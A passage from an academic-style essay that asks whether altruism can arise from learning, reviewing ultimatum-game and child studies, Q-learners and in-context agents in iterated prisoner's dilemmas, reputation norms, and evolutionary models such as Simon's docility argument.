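The same objection applies to the finding that people can learn to dislike having more than others. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In one experiment, 200 people decided whether to accept or reject offers on behalf of a "teacher". Half had a teacher who rejected offers that gave the teacher too little or too much, and half had a teacher who rejected only those that gave too little. In the usual form of the game, a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing,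 so rejecting a generous offer hurts the person who made it. A fairness rule can spread in this way without anyone becoming more concerned about the other player's welfare.

Rigoli finds the best evidence for new values in studies of young children. In one by Greer and Singer-Dudek, children aged 3 to 5 received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. After the children saw others receive the discs, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli argues that the discs must have become valuable in themselves, since the children had never seen them lead to anything else. This conclusion seems premature, because a child who sees an adult handing out discs to other children may well suppose that they are good for something, or may simply not want to be left out.

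Some evidence also suggests that people adopt a goal only if they already care about it to some extent. Rigoli describes an experiment by Aarts and colleagues in which reading about someone trying to earn money made participants pursue money more in a later task, but only if they had cared about money beforehand. A recent meta-analysis found the evidence for such effects inconclusive. If the pattern is real, though, it fits the idea that observing generous people can strengthen a weak concern for others but can't create one.

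### How a means could become an end

The inference view may hold even if people don't adopt others' goals directly, provided they can learn to value the sight of a happy partner and keep valuing it after the benefits it once predicted are gone. Rigoli describes a similar effect in an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that caused sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They should have stopped if they had wanted the cue only as a route to sugar water.

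Signs that are further removed from the reward may depend on it even less. Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the visual cue. When he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but continued to respond to the tone. A partner's smile is also several steps away from the favour that might follow. But these animals were responding to the tone, not working to obtain it, so the comparison with a person who works to make others happy is only suggestive.

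Values learned in this way don't last indefinitely. Rigoli reports that animals stop working for a cue if it appears often enough without the original reward. A conditioned response that has faded in one place can return in another, but nobody knows whether learned values do the same. If they do, someone who stopped caring about strangers' pleasure over many anonymous laboratory games might care about it again outside the laboratory.

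### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test whether observers acquire a new value, an experiment could give them the partial view that Seymour and his colleagues describe. The experimenters would first measure the observers' initial generosity by having them make anonymous gifts. The observers would then watch players in a repeated game press a blue button to send money to a partner. They would see the partners' pleasure and the players' growing wealth, but not the favours that the partners later return. They would make no predictions and receive no feedback, so nobody would reward them for agreeing with the players. A control group would watch players who became just as rich without affecting anyone else.

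Observers would then play with new partners, to whom they could send money only by a new action, such as typing a code. Half would play repeatedly with the same partner. The other half would play once, anonymously, and would have to show that they understood that nothing could come back to them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of giving, compared with the control group:

| What observers have learned | When partners can repay them | When partners can't repay them |
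|---|---|---|
| To press the blue button | No extra giving | No extra giving |
| That pleasing partners pays | Extra giving | No extra giving |
| To value partners' pleasure | Extra giving | Extra giving |

The last column is a devaluation test for a goal learned by observation. If people give more even when they know they can't be repaid, they have learned more than how to succeed. The initial gifts would show whether this happens only among people who were already somewhat generous.

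The experimenters could then reveal that the players had been computers following a script. Someone who had treated the players' choices as evidence about what they themselves liked should go back to their earlier level of giving, because the evidence was worthless. But if they had learned to value the partners' pleasure, that value should fade only with experience. Repeating the anonymous gifts a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

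### Agents built to adopt the goals they infer

Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game shows why it matters whether an agent adopts the goals it infers. The players were 190 Americans who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino players to be more altruistic. In the first round, when players had the shorter walk to the onions, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. But people varied a lot within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21), and the groups did not differ significantly in the third round.

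In the second round, players moved to the side of the kitchen with the longer walk. Half had a computer-controlled partner that shared onions with them, and half had one that never did. When players returned to the easier side for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before. Both groups had experienced the longer walk, so needing help was not enough to make players more generous. Players who received help had both seen generosity and benefited from it, so they may have adopted the partner's values, repaid a favour, or concluded that sharing was normal in this game. Sharing also lowered only their score, because the researchers did not pay them according to how many soups they made.

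The researchers inferred higher rewards from the Latino group than from the White group for having an onion on the counter players used to pass onions, and for the other player holding one. An agent that maximised the Latino group's inferred rewards was more likely to share than one that used the White group's, including in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

The researchers then tested the inferred rewards in a task about money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's rewards donated more often. But the researchers had to tell the agents that an onion in the first task corresponded to money in the second. They also didn't ask people from the two groups to play the new game, so we don't know whether those people would have behaved as the agents did.

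These agents became altruistic only because Oliveira and colleagues built them to adopt the inferred rewards. An agent rewarded only for its own soups could have used the same estimate of how much players valued sharing to decide how long to wait at the counter for a free onion.

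## What artificial agents learn when rewarded only for their own gains

The agents in the cooking game became generous because Oliveira and colleagues had them adopt other people's rewards. A stricter test is to train agents with a selfish reward, which counts only their own payoff. If they learn to help each other, their helping can't have started from concern for others.

Seymour and colleagues wrote that simple algorithms such as Q-learning readily reach cooperation without planning, citing three studies. But early work on these methods mostly concerned games with no real conflict between private and joint gain. Shoham, Powers and Grenager explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003) that Littman studied zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can benefit from cooperating. Hu and Wellman designed their method for a wider range of games, but could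 guarantee success only in games very similar to those of pure conflict or pure common interest.

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), Claus and Boutilier studied games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one game, each player chose between two actions, and both received 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. Q-learners soon learned to match, but neither could have gained by failing to match.

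Learners could do badly even when their interests were identical. In another game, each player had three actions. Both received 10 if both chose the first or both chose the third, and 2 if both chose the second. Both received a penalty if one chose the first and the other the third, and any other combination gave 0. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the partner is still trying actions at random. The first action then earns (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average and the second earns 0.67, so the players almost always end up with 2.

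### Why independent learners defect

Claus and Boutilier used the term independent learners for agents that each maximise their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Suppose two of them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each stores only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Defecting always earns more in the current round. Neither learner keeps a record of past moves, so each is in the same situation every round, whatever either of them just did. It therefore can't learn that defecting brings retaliation, and it can't retaliate when its partner defects.

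*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that, for such learners, mutual defection is always stable and no stable outcome gives cooperating a higher value than defecting. In some games the two values can settle at the same level, and the learners then cooperate part of the time, but Bertrand and colleagues describe this as an artefact of having no memory.

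### Remembering one round

The prospects improve if each learner remembers what both players did in the previous round. It then stores separate values for cooperating and defecting after each of the four possible outcomes. When two such learners use the same strategy and rarely experiment, only three strategies can be stable:

| Previous round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
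|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| One defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat is missing because it isn't the best reply to itself. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the player whose turn comes first gets 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3. That player would get 30 by forgiving the defection and restoring mutual cooperation, so a learner would drift away from tit-for-tat.

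Grim trigger is stable but fragile, because learners have to try the other action occasionally to find out how much reward it brings. If each of the two learners does so in 0.5% of rounds, cooperation breaks down after about 100 rounds on average. It resumes only when both happen to cooperate in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds on average.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers much faster. After one player defects, both defect once and then cooperate again. But with the payoffs used so far, this punishment is too mild to deter betrayal. A betrayer earns 5 and then 1, while a cooperator earns 3 and then 3. The totals are equal, but later rewards count for less, so betrayal is always slightly better. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the discount factor is larger than the gain from betrayal divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. Here that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 −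 1) = 1, and a discount factor is always below 1, so the strategy is not stable. If betrayal earned 4 instead of 5, the discount factor would only have to be above 0.5.

### A proof that Q-learners can cooperate

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof assumes that this strategy is stable in the game, that the learners experiment little or not at all, and that their starting values are optimistic about cooperation. It also assumes self-play, in which both players use a single shared table of values.

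For example, suppose betrayal pays 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. After mutual defection, the stored value of defecting starts at 20 and that of cooperating at 15. After mutual cooperation, the two values start at 28 and 25. Learning then goes through three stages if the players never experiment:

1. Both players defect and receive 1 each time, so the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 20 towards 10, which is what endless mutual defection is worth. After 69 rounds it drops below 15 and they try cooperating.
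2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. This is worth much less than 28, and after six more rounds the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls below 25.
3. They now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The value of doing so climbs from 25 towards 30, and they never stop.

If the value of cooperating after mutual defection had started below 10, the players would never have tried it. The shared table also matters because it makes both players switch in the same round. A learner with its own table that switched first would have received 0 while its partner was still defecting, and might have learned not to try again. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on self-play.

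Other learners used a neural network instead of a table. They first played against a random partner, which taught them to defect, and then against themselves while experimenting less and less. They reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps.

Experiments with two separate learners suggest that the shared table isn't essential. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), Barfuss and Meylahn gave each learner its own values and an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. In one of their games, mutual cooperation paid 1, mutual defection 0, betrayal 1.5 and being betrayed −0.2. According to their formula, experimentation makes cooperation harder to sustain. Win-stay, lose-shift needs a discount factor above 0.5 if the learners never experiment, 0.60 if they choose at random in 10% of rounds, and 0.93 if they do so in 30%. Mutual defection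 is stable under all these conditions.

Barfuss and Meylahn then removed chance from learning, so that each update followed the average result of a strategy. At most 40–50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when agents learned slowly and rarely experimented. When they restored chance, the share rose above 80%. They suspect that chance runs of good or bad results move learners away from the other two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift.

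But this took about 100,000 rounds when the learners updated their strategies in large batches, and about a million when they updated after every round. A person who dealt with the same partner fifty times a day would need about 55 years to play a million rounds. So selfish Q-learners can find cooperation without planning, as Seymour and his colleagues claimed, but their word "readily" is an exaggeration. Their main account, in which a planner starts the cooperation and a habit takes over, is more plausible for people.

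The strategies these learners find are also far from kind. Bertrand and colleagues were interested in pricing software, which can learn to keep prices high by punishing any seller that cuts them. The sellers then cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which adopting such software raised profit margins only where competitors had adopted it too.

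A habit learned this way might still lead to altruistic behaviour towards a stranger, but perhaps not for long. In the example where betrayal pays 4, a fully trained learner values continued cooperation at 30 and betrayal at 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2. The two values are close because its partner forgives quickly. If the learner then meets cooperative strangers once each and treats them like its old partner, the first encounter lowers the value of cooperating to 27.3, and it defects in the second. This habit is less secure than one learned with unforgiving partners. The learner in the earlier section on habits, whose partners never forgave a betrayal, first defected in the tenth encounter.

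### Helping strangers for the sake of a good name

Selfish learners can also come to help partners they may never meet again, if others hear about it. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 50 Q-learners in a game where one agent could give up 1 unit of reward to give another 10. A social norm, a rule for judging actions, gave each donor a good or bad reputation. Each agent saw the other's reputation before deciding whether to give, and treated any gift it received as a reward for what it had last done in a similar situation. It could therefore learn that giving increased its own reward, without any record of who had given what to whom. Whether the agents learned to give depended heavily on the norm.

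*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results from a simulation of a larger population, in which 500 Q-learners played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners and could see both players' reputations.

| Norm | What earns a good reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Helping the good and refusing the bad | Cooperation |
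| Simple standing | Anything except refusing the good | Cooperation |
| Image score | Helping anyone | Defection |
| Shunning | Helping the good | Defection |
| All bad | Nothing | Defection |

The image score norm rewards every act of help, but it fails because an agent that refuses to help a defector loses its own good reputation. This discourages agents from withholding help from those who never give any. Under stern judging and simple standing, agents can refuse to help defectors without losing their reputation. Once enough agents did this, the rest of the population quickly switched to cooperating.

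These encounters are one-shot but not anonymous, and a good reputation brings later help from other agents. The agents' cooperation is therefore prosocial but not altruistic. To test whether helping had become a habit, an experimenter would have to hide the reputations after training and measure how long the agents kept helping.

### Playing against an unknown opponent

A learner that remembers only one round has a fixed response to each outcome, which changes only through slow learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could adapt within a single game in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The agents were sequence models, neural networks that take in the history of a game so far and produce the next move. Training changed the network's internal settings, or weights, but these stayed fixed during a game, so the agent adapted only through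 what it had seen of its opponent. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore always lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff. The researchers treated 100 rounds as approximating an endless game because they considered the networks too small to exploit the fact that the game would end. Their reasoning resembles Neyman's argument about players who cannot count the rounds.

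An agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Five random numbers defined the fixed strategy: its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, a standard model-free method called A2C, strengthens actions that turn out better than expected. The second, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, is model-based. Its network learns to predict moves and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds, and favours actions that lead to higher simulated rewards. The researchers then retrain the network on the games it has played.

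With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers also trained agents under two altered conditions. In one, the agent knew from the start of each game whether its opponent was another learner and, if not, exactly which fixed strategy it used. In the other, the agent never faced opponents with fixed strategies. Under both conditions, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

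Cooperation is a surprising result of playing against random strategies, because most of them reward defection. With these payoffs, cooperating in every round scores higher than defecting in every round against only about 7% of such strategies. If the agents had carried over what usually worked against their fixed opponents, they would have defected against each other as well.

### How pressure leads to cooperation

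Weis and colleagues explain the result by a chain of effects, which they tested one at a time. They first trained agents against the fixed strategies alone. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% of the time after the agent defects, always cooperating earns 0.8 a round and always defecting earns 0.2. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time regardless, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. An agent that doesn't know which opponent it faces has to find out from the opponent's moves. The trained agents did this and switched within a game to whatever worked best.

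This adaptability makes an agent open to extortion. An opponent might, for example, never cooperate after the agent defects and cooperate only 60% of the time after the agent cooperates. The agent does better by always cooperating, which earns it 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round, than by always defecting, which earns it 0. The opponent then earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 a round, more than it would get if both always cooperated. An agent that defected regardless would give the opponent no reason to cooperate even 60% of the time.

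To see whether learners would discover extortion, the researchers stopped training one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to push the old one into cooperating on unfair terms. Its average reward was about 0.9 with the predictive method and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 under full mutual cooperation. In both cases it received more than the old agent.

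Two of the extorting agents then played each other while both continued to train. Each now gained more from its opponent by cooperating than by defecting. Both cooperated more as a game went on, and with further training they came to cooperate from early in the game. Agents trained with the predictive method reached stable cooperation. Those trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

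Training with both kinds of opponent combines these effects. The fixed strategies force an agent to keep adapting, which leaves it open to pressure from other learners. An agent that knows its opponent's identity from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, and an agent trained without fixed opponents never learns to adapt. This would explain why cooperation failed in both altered conditions.

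The separate experiments show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but not that it is the only cause when the opponents are mixed. Cooperation could also come from the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, which depends on doubt about the other player. Telling players who they are facing would remove that doubt and, in a game of known length, end the cooperation. Weis and colleagues have some direct evidence for extortion. Partway through the mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later on. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can put pressure on its opponent only while the opponent is still working out how to respond.

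### Inference in the service of self-interest

This is strong evidence that agents with no concern for others can learn to cooperate, even when no designer tells them how their opponents learn. Their cooperation was not altruistic, however, because they had plenty to gain from helping, unlike Yoshida and Man's selfish agents. Two cooperating agents each earned 1 a round instead of 0.

The result also gives little evidence that inference about others produces concern for them. The agents became good at predicting what an opponent would do, and used this to exploit opponents that couldn't respond. They cooperated with other learners only because exploitation had stopped working. Training didn't change what they were rewarded for. They also had no reason to adopt a surrogate goal, because they received their own payoffs directly and didn't have to guess what the goal was.

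The agents might still behave altruistically in a one-shot encounter, but all their games had 100 rounds. The simplest test would be to stop a game after one round, but we would learn little from it. The agents had no information about the length of a game, so they would make the same move in a one-round game as in the first round of a longer one.

A better experiment would mix long and one-round games during training and give the agents a cue to each game's length. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects. Always cooperating would earn 100 points in a 100-round game and 1 in a one-round game, while always defecting would earn 2 in either. If the cue were useless, cooperating would earn more on average as long as more than one game in 99 was long. Selfish agents should then learn to cooperate in both kinds of game, and their cooperation in the one-round games would be altruistic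 behaviour. If the cue were perfect, they should learn to defect in the one-round games. Cooperation that survived long training with a perfect cue would be hard to explain by selfish learning.

To test for a habit, the experimenter could train agents to respond to the cue, then have them play many cooperative games with the same partner, then return them to one-round games. If cooperation is a habit, model-free agents should keep cooperating for a while despite the cue, and for longer if they played more cooperative games. Model-based agents should stop sooner, because they can simulate a game with no later rounds. The two training methods that Weis and colleagues used would allow this comparison. However, A2C agents also base their moves on the history of the current game, so their behaviour could change quickly without further training.

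### Why language models are a different case

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, because these also adapt in context and learn from very varied data. This is a conjecture, since their own agents were small networks trained only on prisoner's dilemmas.

Language models are also a poor test of whether altruism can emerge from selfish rewards. They first learn from a large amount of human writing, including stories about generosity, moral advice and explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. Developers then usually train them to give answers that people find helpful. A model that gives money away in a dictator game may be imitating writing in which people share, or following its training to be helpful. Giving the money away is also no sacrifice for the model unless its payoff in the game is connected to what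 it was trained to pursue.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may conclude that defection is the dominant strategy and choose it. Deliberation could be overriding a cooperative habit, or training on mathematics and other problems with a single correct answer might have taught the model to treat the game as a puzzle about maximising its score. Comparing the same model with and without written reasoning would show whether reasoning changes its choice, but not why it tends to cooperate or defect without reasoning. To find that out, researchers would need to compare versions of a model from before and after each stage of training, or train one from the start on data with no examples of human generosity.

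## Whether selection or exploitation removes learned altruism

The designer of an artificial agent can leave a wasteful habit in place indefinitely, but natural selection tends to remove such habits. If helping strangers leaves people with slightly fewer surviving offspring, helpers should become rarer in each generation, unless whatever makes them help also benefits them in some other way. Helpers may also be exploited within their own lifetimes by people who notice the habit.

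### Selection on how people learn

Seymour and his colleagues answer that evolution acts mainly on how people learn rather than what they learn. On their account, people inherit systems for forming habits and for learning by watching others, not a rule for helping strangers. They use the same systems to prepare food, handle tools and speak. A mutation that weakened these systems might prevent some unprofitable kindness, but it would also make people worse at cooking and speaking.

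This explains how altruism could survive with no benefit of its own. But it assumes that selection must keep or discard a learning system as a whole. Selection might instead adjust the system, for example by making people quicker to drop a habit of giving than a habit of peeling fruit. Selection would spare learned altruism only if such adjustments reduced fitness more than they improved it.

### A tax on being teachable

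The psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), had already put a similar argument into a simple model, which measures the effects of altruism in offspring. He first considers altruism that is simply inherited. Altruists and selfish people receive the same help on average, but each altruist has c fewer offspring because they help others. Altruists therefore die out, no matter how much their help benefits others.

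Simon then supposes that people differ in docility, by which he means readiness to accept what others teach. Docile people pick up skills and manners that bring them d extra offspring. But they can't tell which lessons are for their own benefit, so they also learn to make sacrifices that cost them c. If X is the number of offspring people would otherwise have, p is the share of people who are docile, and b is what each docile person's sacrifices add to the population's offspring, then

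- docile people have X + d − c + bp offspring
- everyone else has X + bp

Both groups receive bp, so docile people become more common whenever d is larger than c. If docility adds 0.5 offspring and the sacrifices subtract 0.2, docile people have 0.3 more offspring than the rest. Simon compares c to a tax that society imposes on the benefits of being teachable.

He also considers what tax would increase a society's number of docile people fastest. Suppose a sacrifice of c adds √c offspring to the population. When a fifth of people are docile, most of the benefit goes to others, and the best tax is 0.01 offspring per docile person. When everyone is docile, it is 0.25. A society can therefore raise the tax as altruists become more common, as long as c stays below d.

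Simon thinks people learn most of what they know without checking it. They avoid hot stoves without having touched one, and worry about cholesterol without reading the medical evidence. Some of what they accept this way benefits others more than themselves. For example, they believe they should vote, although a single vote is very unlikely to change the result. Gintis (2004) turned the idea into a genetic model, in which one gene controls the capacity to internalise norms. Altruistic norms can then "hitchhike" on the general tendency of internalised norms to benefit the people who hold them.

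Giving away €4 in a laboratory probably does not reduce the number of children a person has, so selection has almost nothing to act on. Only larger sacrifices, such as risking one's life for a stranger, need a large d to protect them from selection.

### Sorting the useful lessons from the costly ones

When d exceeds c, docile people do better than people who can't be taught, but docile people could still do worse than people who learn the useful lessons and reject the costly ones. If these selective learners could sort the lessons perfectly, they would each have c more offspring than docile people and would eventually replace them.

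Sorting lessons imperfectly may not be worthwhile. A sceptic who rejects a share f of the costly lessons and, by mistake, a share g of the useful ones does better than a docile person only if fc is larger than gd. With d at 0.5 and c at 0.2, rejecting half of the costly lessons gains the sceptic 0.1. Wrongly rejecting a fifth of the useful ones would cancel this gain, even if checking took no effort. If d were ten times c, the sceptic would have to be more than ten times as likely to reject a costly lesson as a useful one.

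Simon accepts that his mechanism would work less well if people could recognise altruistic lessons. He replies that they recognise them very imperfectly, that checking every lesson would use up much of the benefit of being taught, and that guilt and shame make people follow rules even when they know the rules are against their interests. People could also avoid the tax by pretending to follow the rules, but he thinks there are severe limits on how well people can deceive each other. *Simon’s Selection Theory* examines the model's further assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. Where they don't, d is small, so there is little to tax.

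Some lessons must be harder to judge than others. Few people could work out for themselves whether a traditional way of preparing a root removes a poison, but it seems much easier to see that a stranger who is about to leave the country won't return a favour. If selection can remove any part of learned altruism, it should be able to remove altruism towards such strangers.

### Generosity when the future is uncertain

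Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested this by simulating selection. In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs, and each pair played either a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and, in the examples below, raised its partner's by 3. Before playing, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher if the game was repeated. It then either played tit-for-tat or defected in every round.

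In the first set of simulations, agents used Bayes' rule to decide whether a game was more likely to be one-shot or repeated. The probability that an agent would cooperate despite believing the game was one-shot started near zero, the value usually considered rational. It then evolved over 10,000 generations as agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. The table shows where this probability ended up when half of all games were repeated.

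| Chance that a game believed to be one-shot is repeated | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation in games believed to be one-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

The payoffs explain why, by the same reasoning as for the earlier threshold of one repeated encounter in nine. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating in a ten-round game earns 20 points and defecting earns 3. In a one-shot game, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. At a 16% chance of repetition, cooperating therefore earns about 1.9 points more than defecting on average (0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1). At 7% the advantage is only about 0.3 points, which may be why cooperation in the last row didn't rise further.

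In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing that a game was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need so much that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

This is a stronger defence of altruism than the one Seymour and his colleagues gave. Selection in these simulations could change how agents responded to one-shot games without changing anything else they did, and it made them more generous. But the agents inherited their generosity instead of learning it, so the result supports the habit view only indirectly. It shows that selection need not remove a tendency to treat strangers as possible friends, whatever its origin.

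The result depends on the agents' limited options. An agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting, so it lost the benefits of cooperation if the game was repeated. Suppose an agent could instead defect once, accept one round of retaliation, and cooperate from then on. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, it would score 3, then −1, then 2 in each of the other eight rounds, for a total of 18. That is only 2 points less than it would score by always cooperating, and in a one-shot game it would still gain 1 point by defecting. It would therefore do better than cooperating from the start whenever the chance of repetition was below one third, and both of the chances in the table are well below that.

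Delton and colleagues also ran simulations with partners who permanently stopped cooperating after a single defection. Caution would not work against such partners, and agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot games. So the danger that a bad start will ruin the relationship protects generosity at a first meeting. That danger seems realistic for some relationships, such as a business partnership, but less so for neighbours who will go on meeting whatever happens.

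McNally and Tanner asked about flexible and forgiving strategies in a published comment. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) replied that agents are unsure which move is the last as well as which games are one-shot, and that selection should generally favour generosity whenever both sides gain from cooperating. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, recreated the model with help from two of its creators but rejected their conclusion. He argued that the model instead shows the benefits of a norm psychology. That would bring the explanation closer to Simon's, because people who readily learn their group's norms will also learn the costly ones.

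### When agents can pay to think

Agents in Bear and Rand's model must give up some of their payoff to deliberate, and they can't tell a one-shot game from a repeated one without deliberating. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, report that only two of the many possible kinds of agent prevail under these conditions: one that always defects without deliberating, and one that cooperates by intuition but deliberates and defects in one-shot games when the loss from deliberating is small enough.

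Mosleh and Rand placed 100 such agents on networks where they played only with their neighbours. A successful agent's strategy could replace a neighbour's, which can represent reproduction or imitation. When agents had fewer neighbours, intuitive cooperation took over with a smaller share of repeated games, and agents gave up less of their payoff to deliberate. Cooperating gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up, and when agents had fewer than four neighbours, cooperation prevailed even if every game was one-shot. This happened because strategies spread locally, so a cooperator's neighbours were mostly cooperators too. Such clustering can protect generosity in a village, but participants in an anonymous experiment have no particular reason to expect a partner who resembles them.

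*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* makes the main criticism, which is that the model takes a one-sided view of thinking. Mosleh and Rand accept that this one-sidedness depends partly on their assumption that the cost of deliberating is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With other distributions of this cost, agents that defect by intuition and deliberate in order to cooperate can succeed.

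Suppose, for example, that 30% of games are repeated, and that deliberating carries no penalty half of the time and a payoff penalty of 1 otherwise. Everyone defects by intuition, but deliberates when there is no penalty and then cooperates if the game is repeated. A partner in a repeated game therefore cooperates half the time, and cooperating with them earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average. An agent that cooperated by intuition would gain 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 from repeated games and lose 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in one-shot games, so it does better to defect. Deliberating despite the penalty would also gain it only 0.45, which is less than the penalty. No agent gains by changing its strategy, even though deliberating makes these agents more cooperative.

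Intuitive cooperation would also be stable here once it was common, so the outcome depends on how common it is at the start. On the habit view, planners could cooperate first, and learning could then make cooperation intuitive within a lifetime.

### One general rule or many particular ones

Seymour and his colleagues defended habits on the grounds that a separate rule for every exception would be too complex. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, make a related argument precise, but for a preference instead of a habit. In their example, two players each choose how much effort to make. A player who makes effort a, with a partner who makes effort a′, earns

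a(κa′ + 1 − a)

where κ measures how much each player's effort helps the other, or harms them if κ is negative. Players may also give the partner's payoff a weight w alongside their own.

Earlier research found that if players can see each other's weights, evolution leads to a w of κ/(2 − κ). If κ is 0.5, for example, w is one third. Each player then makes an effort of 0.75 and earns about 0.47, while two selfish players would each make an effort of 0.67 and earn about 0.44. Caring benefits a player because a partner who can see it responds with more effort. These players have an other-regarding preference, but their behaviour is prosocial and not altruistic, because they benefit from it.

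DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that players might instead commit to a fixed level of effort, regardless of what the partner wants. In a single game, this takes less thought than working out the best response to each partner. If the extra thought carries any penalty, however small, the only stable strategy is to make the effort that two selfish players would make. A penalty on complexity therefore removes concern for others when there is only one game to play.

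With several games, the comparison can go the other way, because a player who uses fixed actions may need a different one for each game, whereas a single weight on the partner's payoff works in all of them. In simulations with two games, players in populations of ten came to care about each other when the penalty for each additional stored action was large enough. But that penalty had to be about 100 to 200 times the penalty for the extra reasoning. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio might look unrealistically large, but suggest that the penalty for being able to reason is fixed, while the penalty for learning a separate response for each situation and recognising when to use it keeps recurring.

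Simplicity favours a general attitude to other people, but not necessarily a kind one. When effort harmed the partner, players evolved a negative weight, or spite. An even mixture of helpful and harmful games (κ of 0.5 and −0.5) produced mild altruism. But when most games were slightly helpful (κ of 0.05), about one strongly harmful game in ten (κ of −0.75) was enough to make players spiteful. The results also depend on players knowing each other's preferences, an assumption DiGiovanni and colleagues defend on the grounds that people can learn them over repeated dealings. A stranger in an anonymous experiment can't do this, so caring about that stranger brings no benefit and could survive only as an extension of a rule that is beneficial elsewhere.

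### Learning what the partner is like

An agent could also protect itself by learning how each partner behaves. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, tested such learners against reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. A reactive player cooperates with probability x after the partner cooperates and y after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat has x = 1 and y = 0, and a player who always defects has x = y = 0.

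The learner starts by treating all values of x and y as equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule after each round, and then uses the most probable values as its own. Patra and colleagues call this Bayesian tit-for-tat, because the learner copies the partner's whole disposition instead of just the last move. They compared it with reactive strategies at 2,601 combinations of x and y, in games of 700 rounds. A strategy resists invasion if a few players using the other strategy would do worse than the majority.

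When cooperating gave the partner only twice what the cooperator gave up, and later rounds counted for much less than earlier ones, the learners resisted invasion by fairly cooperative strategies, those with x + y above 1 and y above about a quarter. More selfish strategies mostly resisted invasion by the learners. When later rounds mattered more, or the partner gained ten times what the cooperator gave up, the learners could also resist players who always defected.

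Patra and colleagues explain this with a rough calculation. If a cooperator loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, two learners playing each other each earn about 1 point a round, while a constant defector earns about 0.75 against a learner because the learner soon stops cooperating. But constant defection was also stable, so a few learners could not take over a population of defectors.

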